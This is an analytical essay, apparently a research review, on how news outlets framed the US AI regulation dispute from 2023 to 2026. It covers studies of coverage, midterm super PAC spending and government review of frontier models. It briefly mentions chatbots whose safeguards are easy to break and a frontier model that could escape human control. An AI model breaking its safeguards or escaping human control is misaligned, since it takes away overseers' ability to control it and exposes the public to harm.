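None of this explains the reports in the table very well. TIME has hosted four Tarbell fellows and was the only one of the six newsrooms to quote the Future of Life Institute on the vote. But TIME lists Perrigo and Chow as its own correspondents, and an institute that campaigns on AI safety is an obvious source for the story. If safety donors had steered the coverage, safety groups would probably have appeared in more than two of the six reports.

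The AI industry also funds journalism. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Richard Tofel (2026) calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism and says it has given newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years. Tofel used to run the business side of ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and has consulted for two organisations that distribute the money. He urges caution, though he doesn't think newsrooms should vet donors for their politics and doesn't question how they are using these grants.

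In July 2026 OpenAI promised another $5 million, plus $3 million in credits for its technology, to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. In Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), an OpenAI executive says the partnerships "demonstrate that the technology can benefit society". Unlike Tarbell's grants, this money isn't meant for AI coverage. But local newsrooms report on data centres, and some may have to cover a dispute over one that OpenAI wants to use. Their readers would then need the same kind of disclosure that OpenAI obtained from NBC.

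## Do studies of news coverage show the shift?

Searches of academic databases and the web found no study that directly tests whether reporters changed whom they presented as the main opponents in the AI dispute after 2024. Such a study may exist, perhaps on a single event such as the Paris summit. Researchers have published many *content analyses* of AI news, in which people or computers sort articles by fixed rules and count them. But the most relevant ones cover news only up to 2024 or earlier, so they miss the Paris summit, Trump's action plan and the fight over state laws. They still show what coverage was like before the supposed change, and some of what looked new in 2025 was already present in it.

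### What a direct test would need

To test for the shift, researchers would have to follow the same outlets before and after 2024, randomly sample their articles on AI policy, and record which people or groups the reporter presented as opponents in each one. If the shift is real, the share of articles that set ethics researchers against safety advocates should fall, and the share that set safety advocates against industry or the government should rise. A hand-chosen sample like the eight articles on the moratorium can't show this because it has no matching set from 2023.

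Political scientists already have a suitable method, called *claims analysis*. *Between welcome culture and border fence* (2021), a study of German newspaper reports on the refugee crisis, explains the method. A claim is a demand, proposal or criticism that somebody supports or rejects. Coders record who makes each claim, and researchers then draw a network linking people who make the same claims. People who share many claims form a coalition, and researchers can track how coalitions change over time.

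In articles about SB 1047, coders would record that Scott Wiener supported compulsory testing of frontier models and that Andrew Ng rejected it. They would also record that Alex Hanna, from the ethics camp, wanted legislators to consider a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations. Zoe Lofgren would be harder to place. She had doubts about the bill, as the investors did, but one of her reasons was that it neglected discrimination, which is an ethics researcher's complaint. A good test would need to include both people's positions on the bill and their reasons, because a network based only on positions would put Lofgren with Andreessen Horowitz, while one based only on reasons would put her closer to Hanna.

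Researchers would also have to compare similar events, because open letters and bills prompt different arguments. A sample with mostly letters in 2023 and mostly bills in 2024 would show a shift even if reporters had not changed their habits. A fairer comparison would use only bills, such as the EU's AI Act in 2023, SB 1047 in 2024 and the moratorium in 2025.

Other researchers have used parts of this design. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* compares coverage before and after a different turning point, the launch of ChatGPT. *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act* follows Spanish reporting from 2020 to 2024 on a single law.

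If the two-camp story fell from 20 per cent of articles to 10 per cent, about 200 randomly chosen articles from each period would be enough to give researchers a four-in-five chance of detecting the fall, by a standard calculation. For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had three graduate students code 208 articles by hand, and they published their coding scheme. Someone could reuse it and add a question about who opposes whom.

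### The race was an old story

The longest count of the competition frame comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. For *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American sources, published between 2012 and 2020. They looked for four frames: competition, killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush.

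Competition was the most common, with 1,702 occurrences, followed by a world without work (688), the gold rush (670) and killer robots (480). In 2020 alone, competition occurred 728 times, almost as often as the other three combined. As a share of all articles about AI, however, it peaked in 2015, then declined and levelled off.

The competition frame is therefore at least a decade older than JD Vance's speech in Paris. Imbrie and colleagues included "Sputnik" among their search terms years before a Trump donor called DeepSeek's model "AI's Sputnik moment".

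But only 2.6 per cent of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI used any of the four frames, and many of the rest were plain financial reporting. The true figure is probably somewhat different, because the researchers found the competition frame by searching for AI within 20 characters of words such as "arms race", "rivalry" and "battle". That search would miss a sentence like "America cannot let China get ahead in AI", and it might wrongly include one about using AI to battle wildfires.

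Many of these articles were also press releases rather than journalism. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, supplied 380 of the 1,702 uses of the competition frame, more than any newspaper or broadcaster. Articles with this frame mentioned Google more often than any other organisation. Much of the "race" before 2021 was evidently companies competing for customers and staff, which has little to do with whether governments should regulate AI.

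The count can't show what happened to the frame after 2020. It also provides little information about either camp of critics, because Imbrie and colleagues mentioned bias as a possible further frame but did not count it, and they categorized the phrase "existential risk" under killer robots.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a geopolitical frame has "overtaken discussions of AI governance" since 2022, and that politicians and industry leaders increasingly use talk of an arms race to resist regulation. This is an argument about policy rather than a count of news stories, but it fits the CSET figures well. The idea of a race was already old by 2022, but its use as a reason not to pass a law may be new. A search for words like "rivalry" can't detect that use. A coder would have to read each article and note whether somebody mentions China to oppose a particular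 rule.

Some people who advise journalists were worried about this kind of coverage before Trump returned to office. In *Jockeying for attention*, published by the Reynolds Journalism Institute on 30 October 2024, Andy Lee Roth and Shealeigh Voitl compared AI news to "horse race" coverage of elections, in which reporters focus on who is ahead. Election research has found that such coverage can increase distrust of politicians and the press and leave voters poorly informed. It also tends to exaggerate the leader's strengths and the weaknesses of whoever is behind. Roth and Voitl saw the same habit in a Wall Street Journal article headlined "How Apple Fell Behind in the AI Arms Race".

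They recommended a principle that the journalism professor Jay Rosen had proposed for elections: "Not the odds, but the stakes." For AI, the stakes include safety, bias, jobs and the environment, so horse-race reporting can push the concerns of both camps out of a story. They also quoted the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who pointed out that AI, unlike a horse on a track, does not progress in a straight line. Roth and Voitl, both critics of the press, considered horse-race reporting an established habit three months before Trump's order on "global AI dominance". They gave examples and did not count articles, so their advice can't show whether such reporting became more common.

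### Ethics was a minor theme before 2023

Two studies of earlier coverage suggest that reporters may not have dropped ethics researchers, even if those researchers seldom appear in news stories from 2025.

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) examined eight newspapers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland from November 2020 to November 2022. The sample ends about two weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Trained coders found a clear storyline about AI in 1,588 articles and sorted the storylines into six frames. Progress was the most common, at 35.5 per cent, followed by scientific and technical uncertainty at 16 per cent and economic consequences at 13.1 per cent. Ethics and morality was the least common. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites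 a review of 30 earlier studies, which likewise found that most coverage was positive and focused on economics.

Zai and colleagues also recorded who was speaking. Journalists supplied 62.6 per cent of the frames, people from business 13.4 per cent and scientists 11.5 per cent. Interest groups had a marginal share. Both camps of critics therefore started with a small share, so a low share for ethics groups in 2025 need not mean they had lost much since 2022.

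The study also shows why automating a direct test is risky. Human coders attributed 3.2 per cent of the frames to politicians, while a computer program that looked for names of people and organisations put politicians at 32.8 per cent. The program counted anyone who was the subject of a sentence, but "Biden signed an order" does not mean that the reporter let Biden explain his view. If the news had simply started to cover more laws, a program like this could easily make it look as though politicians had replaced ethics researchers as speakers.

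Vicsek and colleagues examined 208 articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. A quarter of the articles mentioned bias, marginalisation or inequality, and a fifth mentioned surveillance or privacy. Only a few raised the possibility that AI might threaten humanity's existence, and the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" almost never appeared.

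Although bias was a regular subject, only eight of the 208 articles cited an activist, while 155 cited someone from a company. The figure of eight somewhat understates the ethics camp's presence, because its members could also appear as independent researchers or former employees. Timnit Gebru, for example, appeared as a former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team.

These results also cast doubt on 2023 as a starting point. Reporters almost never mentioned superintelligence before then, so they could hardly have written many stories about a quarrel between the two camps. The two-camp story may have been an unusual episode that lasted about a year. If so, a study that began in 2023 would measure a return to normal and might mistake it for a new trend, so 2021 would be a safer starting point.

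The choice of newspapers also affects the results. The Wall Street Journal emphasised AI's benefits in 58 per cent of its articles, compared with 29 per cent at The Washington Post. A sample with a larger share of Journal articles in later years would seem to show reporters becoming friendlier to the industry.

### Subjects can stay when sides disappear

The largest relevant count covers the years when the two-camp story was at its height. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find 16,312 articles that reported a negative effect of AI, and sorted the effects into categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

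In North America, 50.9 per cent of the articles mentioned "societal" risks and 6.7 per cent mentioned existential ones, although people often complained in those years that talk of extinction was taking over the news. The "societal" category consists largely of economic harm, such as lost jobs, and deception, such as fake election news. People in both camps worry about these, so the 50.9 per cent does not measure attention to the ethics camp's concerns alone.

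A fairer comparison is between discrimination, which Allaham and colleagues placed under legal and rights-related risks, and existential risk. Across all 27 countries, discrimination and bias appeared in 13 per cent of the articles and existential risk in 7.2 per cent, so discrimination still leads, but by less than two to one.

These figures suggest how the ethics camp could have disappeared from coverage of the dispute while its subjects stayed in the news. A reporter can write about a biased hiring program, quote a rejected applicant and a lawyer, and never mention that some researchers consider bias more urgent than extinction. The same reporter can then cover a safety bill as a fight between Wiener and the industry, without presenting ethics groups as a side in the argument.

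The study can't show that this happened, because Allaham and colleagues pooled almost three years of articles without comparing earlier and later ones, and coded the articles by subject rather than by side in the dispute. They could also collect only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so much of the press that policymakers read is probably missing. When they checked the language model against 1,060 summaries that people had coded, it had put about 15 per cent in a plainly wrong category.

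Another study by the same three researchers shows how much the results depend on the choice of categories. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, covered six countries over the same period but used a different list of risks. In the American articles, "discrimination and toxicity" had a share of 20.2 per cent and "AI system safety, failures and limitations" 20 per cent. The safety category includes ordinary weaknesses, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break, as well as the end of civilisation, so the similar shares don't show that the two camps' concerns were getting equal attention.

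The categories also hide political differences. Right-wing American outlets mentioned discrimination and toxicity in 36.1 per cent of their articles, compared with 24.9 per cent at left-wing ones. The right-wing outlets' examples included an image generator that showed the founding fathers as people of colour, which was also Vance's complaint in Paris, so the higher figure does not mean that conservative editors had adopted the ethics camp's concerns. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage programs that discriminated against applicants of colour and a pregnant woman wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error.

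This would be a serious problem for any study that extended the count into 2025. Trump's order against "woke AI" led to many articles about bias in AI models. A program that counts subjects would probably file them under discrimination, making it look as if the ethics camp's main concern was getting plenty of coverage, when the order was partly an attack on that camp.

### Caution, innovation and speed

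Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, came closest to measuring the safety-versus-innovation frame. They asked two language models for the moral of each of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They then grouped the morals into *caution narratives*, about matters such as risk, ethics, regulation and harm, and *innovation narratives*, about progress, opportunity and growth. North American articles were the most cautious.

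Much of that caution had little to do with AI. North American news is more negative in general, and when Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was, the gap between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5. North American articles about AI were 33.1 to 40.8 per cent less likely to be negative than comparison articles that were not mainly about it. A direct test should therefore include articles on other subjects, because a general change in the tone of the news could be mistaken for a change in attitudes to AI.

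The study is less helpful on who opposes whom. "Caution" combines the two camps, so articles about racist algorithms and articles about extinction both count towards it. "Innovation" describes a hopeful story, which need not include anyone who objects to regulation. The articles also cover only January 2022 to 9 September 2024, ending 20 days before Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 with 57 interviews. It identified three main debates about AI: how to build it, whether it is more like a tool or a mind, and how to use it morally. The central decision in the moral debate was whether to slow AI down or speed it up.

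That question resembles the one in the safety-versus-innovation frame, and it divides accelerationists from anyone who wants caution. The interviews took place in 2021 and 2023, so people who worked in AI were probably thinking in these terms before there was a California bill. But Anthis and colleagues studied how people make sense of AI in general, and did not compare how often reporters used each frame before and after 2024.

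Even in 2023, reporters had alternatives to the two-camp story. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by Magalhães and Smit of The New York Times and two leading papers in the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. They found that the papers portrayed a continuing power struggle among governments, companies, experts and citizens, and assumed that AI's impact was unavoidable. Magalhães thought this assumption served big technology companies, and that newspapers should have given more space to people calling for radical resistance. So at least part of the elite press was treating companies as a party to the conflict before SB 1047 existed.

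### Do stories about extinction distract readers?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms, as the ethics camp claims. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain.

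Some participants saw five headlines with their opening text, all on a single theme: AI's existential dangers, its immediate harms, or its benefits. Others saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

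Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

The second experiment did produce one result that points the other way. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once. Hoes and Gilardi then measured the same thing in a larger third experiment with 4,800 people and found no significant effect, so the earlier drop may well have been due to chance.

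*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) adds some evidence from outside the laboratory. In Swedish public debate, the emphasis on short-term risks increased after the release of ChatGPT, while warnings about extinction were spreading internationally. Sweden is only one country, but we would not expect this increase if fear of catastrophe always crowded out other worries.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, that readers who learn about extinction risk stop caring about biased software. They don't test the effect of months of such coverage. They also relied mainly on rating scales, which let people rate both dangers as serious, whereas editors and foundations have to choose which to cover or fund.

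*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi have weakened the case that individuals are distracted, but says the questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open. Those questions matter more to the ethics camp's complaint about 2024, when California's legislators considered a safety bill and a discrimination bill in the same session. To learn whether one bill took attention away from the other, researchers would have to study legislators and editors rather than people reading headlines in a survey.

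## Does "safety versus innovation" describe the dispute accurately?

For most of 2025, the safety-versus-innovation frame described the American dispute fairly well. The Trump administration opposed most safety rules, and technology investors raised money to defeat politicians who wrote them. The frame fits 2026 less well, because by then AI companies and their executives were paying for campaigns on both sides, part of the political right had turned against the industry, and the government had begun to hold back new models.

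### What the frame gets right

Leading the Future, the super PAC network that opposed Alex Bores, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its donors want light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI politics, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, and the same sum from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman.

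Trump officials also pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argued that Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had supported industry lobbyists and undermined consumers and advocates worried about AI's harms. In 2023, the same two writers had described reformers and doomsayers as each other's most prominent opponents.

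People in the dispute also used the frame's words. When the US AI Safety Institute lost "Safety" from its name in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused data-centre construction in 2026, a White House official responded that Democrats wanted to "stifle innovation" and weaken America against China (quoted in Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026)). Transformer's campaign-money tracker sorts super PACs into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", and other reporters have adopted the labels.

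### AI companies on both sides

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Anthropic had cautiously backed the final version of SB 1047 and later endorsed other Californian bills.

SB 53 is weak evidence for Sacks's charge, because its main duties fall on the largest developers and most of them don't apply to start-ups. But a rule can also favour a company that already complies with it, and Anthropic was publishing safety policies before any state required them. Outsiders can't tell how much of Anthropic's support for regulation comes from fear of AI and how much from self-interest. Either way, one of the leading AI companies was asking for rules that other investors in AI wanted to stop.

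The disagreement soon moved into elections. A few months after Leading the Future started, a rival network called Public First began raising money for candidates who want stronger safeguards. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. Sledge (2026) adds in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's donations on elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own money. By 6 November 2026, "pro-safety" super PACs had spent $44.4 million on the congressional elections, more than the $27.9 million spent by "pro-innovation" ones.

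The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the total from all pro-safety groups at $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who took 39 per cent of the vote and had $10 million of support from the former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg.

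NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted the result among Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. But the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same regulation as the man he beat, so the innovation side's victory over the candidate did not defeat his policy. On election night Lasher told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

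The Associated Press' *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026) described this race as a conflict between companies rather than between safety and innovation, as did Rogelberg, who called it a "proxy war". That description is more accurate about the money, but it makes the argument over regulation sound like a commercial rivalry. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that opposed SB 1047, gave Rogelberg a more political explanation. He thought both networks were sending signals to other politicians, with Leading the Future warning that it would target anyone who regulated AI without consulting the industry, and Public First telling them that they would have support.

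### Who won the midterms?

Leading the Future was much more cautious in the general election, spending about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". A third group of super PACs, which Gage calls "AI Populists", concentrated on punishing candidates they saw as friendly to the industry.

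| Super PACs | Main backers | Aim | Results in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Light regulation under one federal law | Lost all three races that Gage counts as competitive |
| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei, Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI money politically toxic | All ten people they opposed lost |

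(Gage scores the populists at 11 out of 11, but both of their groups opposed Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio.)

A candidate's party probably affected the results far more than the candidate's views on AI. Public First's network supported Democrats and Republicans for the same reason, but its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost on a night when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The winning Democrats it supported included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. Public First instead called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

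The many winners Leading the Future backed in safe seats are even weaker evidence. White (2026) observed in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto and AI super PACs were undefeated only in races their candidates were going to win anyway, while most of their money in competitive races backed losers.

Each side could also quote a poll. In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Was this the AI election?* that fewer than 0.5 per cent of people put AI or data centres first in an October poll that let them name any issue. Both figures can be right, because a voter may care a lot about AI but more about the cost of living. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) had reason to claim a victory, but they wrote in *AISN #85*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, that it was unclear how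 strongly AI had affected the congressional elections.

### The labs ask to slow down

The industry's division became harder to describe in September 2026, when leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division called for slower development of the most advanced models. Basu (2026) reported in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Trump's allies saw the warnings as a ploy by dominant companies to get favourable regulation. Sacks replied that OpenAI and Anthropic should slow themselves down.

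A company that sincerely believes its next model is dangerous can stop building it without a law, but the usual reply is that stopping alone may achieve little. Suppose four companies are about equally advanced, and each would accept a six-month delay if the others did. If one stops alone, it loses customers and staff, and the other three build the dangerous model anyway. All four may therefore want a rule requiring the delay, even though none would delay alone. Sacks could fairly answer that the rule would also bind a fifth company that never agreed to it, and that the four leaders would be pleased to see that company held back.

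OpenAI was now hard to place on either side. Its leaders were among those asking for restraint, while its president was one of the largest donors to a network that wants light regulation.

### A divided right

Republicans also disagree among themselves about AI. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* divides them into three camps. Techno-optimists such as Sacks and Andreessen are the smallest camp, but they have money and access to the White House. The skeptics, who include Senator Josh Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, are often religious or populist. They worry about children, lost jobs, and the power of a tiny elite. Most elected Republicans are in between. They usually side with the optimists but make small concessions, such as asking data centres to pay extra for their electricity.

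Hausenloy (2025), writing in UnHerd soon after Trump took office, added a group of national-security hawks and pointed out that its members could want opposite policies. Some hoped to beat China by removing every obstacle for American companies. Others preferred to obstruct China with export controls, secret model parameters and strict security tests. The second group fully accepts the competition frame and still wants a lot of regulation. The right is similarly divided over advanced chips. Sacks has supported letting American companies sell them to China, but many otherwise AI-friendly hawks have not.

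Some of the right's objections have little to do with either safety or innovation. Hausenloy describes religious conservatives who regard an attempt to build "machine gods" as possible heresy. The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* argues that technologists and social conservatives split over what people who lose their jobs to AI are supposed to do instead. Its writer once asked a Silicon Valley investor what kind of small businesses he meant when he promised a flood of new ones, and he said AI replacements for call centres. Call-centre workers may lose their jobs to such businesses even if the AI is perfectly safe.

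The labels can fail to describe even a single organisation. Gage calls Alliance for a Better Future a "pro-AI group" allied with Leading the Future's side. The American Conservative calls it socially conservative and quotes one of its advisers, Brad Littlejohn, comparing unconstrained AI development to a runaway train that is already harming children, workers and communities. The group spent about $1 million supporting Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan. In September Rogers said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development".

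Republicans outside Washington have also proposed safety laws. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* counted nine state bills on developer transparency similar to SB 53. Democrats proposed four, Republicans four, and one had sponsors from both parties.

### A government that promotes dominance and withholds models

Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in February 2025, and the Action Plan that July called for testing frontier models but didn't require it. The administration's attitude changed in spring 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that officials considered it a threat to national security. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government examine their models early. Platformer's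 columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, wrote that Trump was reviving a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had mocked.

On 2 June Trump signed an order that asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to thirty days before release. Just Security noted that the order used the word "voluntary" twice and stated that it did not create a mandatory licence. Its analyst thought Trump could not lawfully have required a licence without an act of Congress or existing legal authority, and the order cited none.

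Ten days later the administration found such an authority in export controls. The Commerce Department stopped foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, in what the Brennan Center (2026) called a "chaotic" ban. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, perhaps because it could not easily check each user's nationality, and restored them on 1 July. In the meantime OpenAI, under government pressure, had limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a few vetted customers, but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

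By August the administration had reportedly finished its voluntary framework but had not published it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether companies could still share their models with other governments. Conner calls the result *de facto licensing* because a company needs no licence by law but in practice waits for the government's approval before it releases a model.

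People who usually disagree about regulation described the system in nearly the same words. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, called the framework voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank generally optimistic about AI, called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". In Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a writer sympathetic to safety rules considered the system the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and companies learned the rules only afterwards.

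Reporters had more trouble fitting the government into a familiar story. Platformer described an "AI doomer moment", as if Trump had joined the safety camp. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter described a "shadow AI policy", in which the White House said AI should not be regulated but intervened company by company. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that the industry had bet heavily on Trump and that some people in it now longed for regulation like Biden's. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and hand a victory to Chinese rivals, the same argument the administration had made against state laws.

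The competition frame explains these events better than "safety versus innovation" does. A government that wants to stay ahead of China has reason both to speed up its companies and to keep their most dangerous products away from foreigners. But the Transformer writer suspected that officials were also using regulation to punish Anthropic. The administration had been feuding with the company since it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. Critics also feared that the government might one day refuse to approve models it considered "woke". Someone who wants independent safety tests could oppose this system as strongly as someone who wants no tests.

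Some reporters soon returned to the simpler picture. In September Basu described Trump as "all gas, no brakes" and quoted his remark that "Whoever wins AI wins". The article did not mention that three months earlier Trump's government had forced two of the most advanced American models off the market.

### Do safety rules slow innovation?

Many people in the dispute say that nobody has to choose between safety and innovation. Wiener and Newsom both said so in 2024, though they disagreed about SB 1047. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hoped for light rules that would address people's main concerns "without sacrificing AI innovation". Some opponents of regulation go further and say their own approach is safer, because they expect strict American rules to give China the lead.

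Whether "safety versus innovation" is a false choice depends on the rule. Safety and progress can go together, as with Anthropic's model Mythos. The National Security Agency used it to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products, so delaying the model for everyone would have left those weaknesses in place for longer. Releasing it to everyone at once would have helped criminals find them too. Anthropic gave defenders access first through a limited preview, which costs the company some sales but lets defenders use the model to make software safer.

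At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, pause advanced development and imprison violators for up to 20 years. A pause is meant to stop a kind of innovation, so its supporters have to argue that the danger justifies the loss. A narrower plan from Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Complying would take a large developer some time and money but would hardly threaten its future. "Safety versus innovation" describes the argument over a pause much better than the argument over a duty to report, yet reporters have used it for both.

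The words also mean different things to different people. A company may count a slightly better chatbot as innovation, while a patient may be thinking of a cure for cancer. A test that delays the chatbot by a month might not delay the cure at all.

### Harm, ownership and use

Unlike SB 1047 and its successors, many AI laws regulate the people who use models. The German Marshall Fund gives several examples: New York City requires employers who use AI in hiring to have it audited for bias, Illinois and Utah ban or regulate AI therapists, and California has consumer protections for companion chatbots. These laws could pass or fail without affecting how quickly anyone develops a frontier model, so a reporter who asks whether they help safety or innovation may miss what they are for.

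The person harmed is also easy to miss. The same article mentions hiring systems that marked down résumés containing the word "women". An applicant rejected by one of these systems has a complaint against the employer, and perhaps the developer, but no particular reason to care whether the developer is ahead of China or whether its next model could escape human control.

"Safety versus innovation" also leaves out who owns the technology. A very safe and innovative AI system could still make a handful of people extremely powerful. Gage's populists think the problem is who controls AI, rather than AI itself, a position close to the AI Now Institute's. Some conservatives want the government to take a share in AI companies, and The American Conservative found supporters and opponents of that idea among both skeptics and techno-optimists.

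Gage objects that the labels "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety" obscure the factions they group together. Transformer's tracker lists Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together as pro-safety, though they mainly oppose the industry's political power. Her guide may also explain why ethics researchers seldom appear in election coverage. She lists them as a separate faction with influence but no political spending, so reporters who track spending will not come across them.

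### The divide reporters put first in autumn 2026

On the day Andrews beat "Data Center Darline", voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Few people who vote against a data centre are deciding whether a frontier model needs a safety test. The result encouraged reporters to divide the dispute differently.

Koebler (2026), in *‘There Is One Fight’*, wrote that American voters had rejected "tech oligarchy". Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, named data centres, AI and tech oligarchs as three of the biggest losers, and cited a count of more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, put voters' anger over data centres on one side and "pro-acceleration groups" on the other. With the articles by Sledge, Stan and White, these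 make six pieces from late October and November that lead with public opposition to the industry's money or projects.

Other reporters led with different divisions. Basu described a dispute over speed, between "let 'er rip" and "hit the brakes". Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, emphasised how little lawmakers agreed on what to do. Hashim and colleagues came closest to the older frame, describing an argument between safety groups and industry-backed groups about whether voters cared. Stan used the heading "Two camps", but the camps were Leading the Future and Public First, each with money from people at a leading AI company.

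These nine articles are a hand-picked group. Most are about one election, and several are by writers who openly criticize the technology industry. Still, none leads with a dispute between ethics researchers and safety advocates, and only one leads with a dispute between safety advocates and industry. The public has taken over much of the role that reporters gave to the safety camp in 2024. This change could be temporary. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) predicted that the winning party would fracture, because the many different types of Democrats who had won agreed on little about AI.

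Hiscott and Hendrycks reported a clash within the safety camp itself that November, between advocates who want to persuade developers to stop making AI more capable and others who want the most responsible developers to stay in the lead.
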